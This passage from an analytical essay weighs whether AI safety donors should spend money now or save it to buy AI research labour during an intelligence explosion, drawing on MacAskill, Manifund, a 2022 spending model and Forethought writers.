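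Waiting could also be the better choice if returns diminished more slowly than logarithmically. Suppose value rises with total spending raised to a power *a*. If *a* is 1, returns don't diminish at all. The next table applies this to Manifund's figures.

| *a* | Extra value from doubling all spending | Value of $1 billion now | Value of $10 billion later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
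| 0.65 | 57% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 0.74 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 10 |

The two gifts are about equal when *a* is 0.65, even with a trillion dollars a year from other donors. The price of labour also matters on these curves. When *a* is 0.5, waiting breaks even with giving now if AI labour does about seven times as much work per dollar as people do now.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI labour would run out of worthwhile things to do as spending on it grew. Without the hiring limit, returns would diminish more slowly, but good research questions would still run short, and a million AI researchers might get through them very quickly. The case for saving would be clearest if AI labour could find new questions as well as answer the existing ones.

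### Giving while people are still in charge

MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI system run a foundation. Manifund thinks that people will already have lost most of their influence by then, and that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment amounts to letting them take over. It would prefer to spend while people still have power and to expand AI use gradually.

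MacAskill himself has argued that some decisions can't wait for future AI systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse warn that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

There might be a useful period, of unknown length, when AI does most of the research and people still make the decisions. If it lasted six months, a funder that took three months to investigate each grant could complete two rounds. A donor who had kept 95 per cent of $10 billion and earned a tenfold return would have $95 billion to spend. If each evaluator could allocate $50 million a year, spending it all in a year would take 1,900 evaluators, many times the number who now judge AI safety grants. The donor would have little choice but to let AI systems pick the grants, which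 is Manifund's concern.

Zvi, whom a reader quoted below the forum version of Carol N's reply, is harsher. He expects that by the time savers want to spend, people will either have already lost or be winning and have plenty of money, so the chances to make a big difference will have passed. He also objects that investing in AI speeds up the problem. That effect is real but small for one donor, because $10 billion is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's value and buying shares from another investor gives the company no new money.

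Carol N traces part of the dispute to a difference in values. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could turn out anywhere from mediocre to extremely good. On that view, steering towards the best outcomes could matter more than preventing extinction, and a donor may have more influence over those outcomes once the explosion has begun. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to wait, because a catastrophe could come first. Most AI safety donors presumably have that priority, so MacAskill's advice may suit them less well, even if he is right about philanthropy in general.

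### Organisations that take years to build

Manifund also argues that early gifts help build organisations that can use later money. A new organisation needs time to work out what to do, develop trust among its staff and persuade outsiders to take it seriously. METR took about four years to grow from a small team to 35 people. An organisation that starts in 2027 might therefore be ready for very large grants by 2031, but one that starts when the explosion begins might never be ready.

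MacAskill accepts much of this. Manifund quotes him dividing philanthropy into ordinary giving, investing to give later, and spending now to help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary grants serve much the same purpose, since they build organisations and help funders learn what works.

The overlap is large for a grant that helps METR train managers and negotiate access to AI companies, and smaller for a study of one current model that will be obsolete in a year. A donor who accepts MacAskill's argument could still spend far more than 5 per cent by choosing grants like the one to METR.

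Some physical projects also need an early start. A commenter on Carol N's post gives the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. AI labour could design a better crop experiment, but it would still have to allow time for the crops to grow. The commenter thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will rise as AGI approaches, so this work should finish well before then.

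Manifund believes donors can also find more to fund today than the "hundreds of millions per year" that MacAskill mentions. It expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US elections and more in 2028, and argues that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. But total election spending is a poor guide to what a safety donor's next dollar would achieve, and charitable money can't pay for election campaigns. Manifund also half-jokingly proposes giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, but the Future Fund's regrantors were slow to use a similar sum.

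The more cautious yearly ceilings given earlier for senior researchers, politics, compute and public awareness total $630 million. Over three years that is $1.9 billion, or 19 per cent of a $10 billion budget, excluding grants to existing research groups or new organisations. Those ceilings are rough and apply to the whole field, but they suggest that 5 per cent is too low for a donor of that size.

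### Spending more now without ruling out AI labour

The 2026 estimate of marginal effectiveness falls between Forethought's position and Manifund's. It puts the money available for AI safety at almost $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic, and concludes that this is about 30 times what safety organisations can use, partly because invested money grows. By its reckoning, spending $1 billion a year for eight years would cost only about $2 billion today, which implies returns of nearly 50 per cent a year.

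The author sees only two uses that might absorb almost unlimited sums: buying AI labour for safety research during an intelligence explosion, and buying control of distant galaxies afterwards, if today's property rights survive and galaxies are for sale. The author says it is unclear whether $10 billion could be spent well on AI labour, and thinks buying galaxies would be a worse use of money than AI safety grants are now, even if a donor's share of the world's wealth grows a hundredfold.

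Even so, the author wants donors to spend more now. If total funding grows, the field will have plenty left for AI labour later, and each donor's early dollars will achieve more. This works only if later donors appear and are willing to pay for AI labour. A donor who doubts that could keep their own reserve, but it needn't be 95 per cent of the budget.

Kaufman's argument for giving early supports this on a much smaller scale. He imagines a donor with $200,000 and a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year.

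| Donor's choice | Charity's income this year | Charity's income next year | Value added on a logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything now | $1.2 million | $10 million | 0.18 |
| Split it evenly | $1.1 million | $10.1 million | 0.11 |
| Wait | $1 million | $10.2 million | 0.02 |

He also argues that the early money lets the charity hire and train people before the larger sum arrives. He regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

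One commenter replied that if large funders saw the new money coming, they would already have moved spending from the rich years to the lean ones, until a dollar did as much good in each. Coefficient's near-tripling of its AI safety grants in 2026 looks like a partial shift of this kind. But Coefficient's trouble with hiring shows that large funders can't expand quickly enough to even out the difference completely.

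Another commenter noted that the best time to give depends on the cause. Anthropic's donors will probably fund research on what happens inside AI models, so anyone else giving to that work should give before those donors do. They are less likely to fund campaigns to pause AI, so a gift to such a campaign would do almost as much good later, unless the pause is urgent.

### A 2022 model of when to spend

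In a model published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. The rest earns interest. The user supplies a forecast of when AGI will arrive, an estimate of how hard it will be to make safe, the growth rate of the money and the rate at which returns on spending diminish. Research and influence can lose value over time, and influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.

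Together, research and influence determine how prepared the funder is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The computer looks for the spending plan that makes this sum as large as possible:

Chance of success = sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance of success given preparedness that year)

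Funders were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year. The modellers concluded that they should spend at least 5 per cent, and up to 35 per cent if AGI is likely by about 2030 and safety is hard. If safety is hard but AGI is more likely around 2050, the figure is 6.5 per cent. An intermediate case gives about 12 per cent.

The modellers also compared the best plan with a steady one that spends 2 per cent of capital a year on research and 2 per cent on influence.

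| Median date for AGI | Gain if safety is easy | Gain if it is medium | Gain if it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.6% |

Timing therefore matters most when AGI is close and the problem is solvable. The gains are relative, so a 12 per cent improvement raises a 10 per cent chance of success to only 11.2 per cent.

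Ignoring investment growth, spending 6.5 per cent of the remaining money each year uses up 18 per cent of a budget over three years. Spending 12 per cent a year uses up 32 per cent, and spending 35 per cent a year uses up 73 per cent. The middle case falls within Manifund's range, and all three are well above the 5 per cent in MacAskill's draft.

That supports Manifund less than it seems to. The model allows for a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend all the remaining money. But the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so they leave out the use Forethought wants to save for.

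A reviewer thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One mistake was that returns before and after the alarm followed different powers of the amount spent, so their relative value depended on the unit of money. If the powers were 0.5 before the alarm and 0.4 after it, spending $1 billion would be worth about twice as much before the alarm as after when measured in millions of dollars, but about eight times as much when measured in single dollars. One of the modellers replied that this doesn't affect the main results, because they include no spending after the alarm, and proposed using the same power in both periods with a multiplier for one of them.

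The assumption of a single funder was never exact, and it fits less well now. A donor who controls part of the field's money has to guess what other donors will do, and they may respond to that donor's choice. If every donor waits for another to fund the early work, nobody funds it. The reviewer preferred to treat the problem as a game between funders, which led to different conclusions but becomes very hard to solve with realistic detail.

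Other readers questioned the results themselves. In the model, spending peaks after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive, because the money keeps growing faster than the chance of AGI falls. One reader wondered whether such an odd result meant that something was wrong with the model. Another suspected that spending much faster could do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for wasting money, whereas the model assumes that useful projects never run out and only become gradually less useful. The modellers were also counting on money that soon disappeared, because they wrote when FTX's foundation was still one of the field's main funders.

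### Whether AI systems can do the research

The proposal depends on AI systems becoming good enough at safety research to be worth buying. In Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), Davidson considers whether a shortage of training data would prevent this. Today's systems need far more examples than people do, and collecting millions of examples for every job could take decades. He expects AI systems to first become very good at AI research and then invent a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs. Collecting the examples for most jobs would then take only a few months.

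He concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. If four successive advances that would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months each took 50 per cent longer, the total would rise from 22.5 months to nearly 34. Progress would still accelerate, but a donor who had planned to buy AI labour in 2029 might have to wait until 2030. He bases his conclusion on reasoning about how learning systems work, not on an experiment that demonstrated it with AI systems.

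One of Davidson's points is a problem for the plan to buy safety research. An AI system may do well at AI research partly because people have written so much about current methods. When it invents a new method, there are no textbooks about it, so the system may understand that method less well than older ones. AI labour might therefore be weakest on the newest systems, where safety researchers would most need help. Davidson expects AI systems to overcome this by generating their own examples, though this would take time.

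James Tillman, also writing for Forethought, describes a development that could let donors usefully spend more on AI labour. A model usually does better on a problem if it can use more compute. Earlier systems stopped improving at about the largest amount of compute they had used on any one problem in training. Some recent models seem to keep improving well beyond that point. If this continues, a donor could usefully spend a very large sum on a single important question.

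Tillman expects the gains to come most easily in subjects such as mathematics and computer security, where a system can detect small steps forward. Such steps are harder to detect in much safety research, which also makes it hard to reward with prizes. The first large purchases of AI labour should therefore go to parts of the field with clear tests, such as finding security flaws or proving that software meets its specification.

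A donor could start testing now how well AI labour does safety research. For $20 million, it could spend $10 million on computing for AI systems to work on 50 open questions from safety groups, and $10 million on people to work on 50 similar questions, or $200,000 per question. Outside researchers would then judge all 100 results without knowing who had produced them, which would cost another $200,000 at ten hours per result and $200 an hour. Repeating the test every six months would show whether AI labour was improving and what each useful result cost, and the donor could release more of the reserve as the results got better. If the judges can't agree on which results are good, the donor shouldn't buy AI labour in bulk, because it couldn't tell whether the money was producing useful research or just convincing papers.
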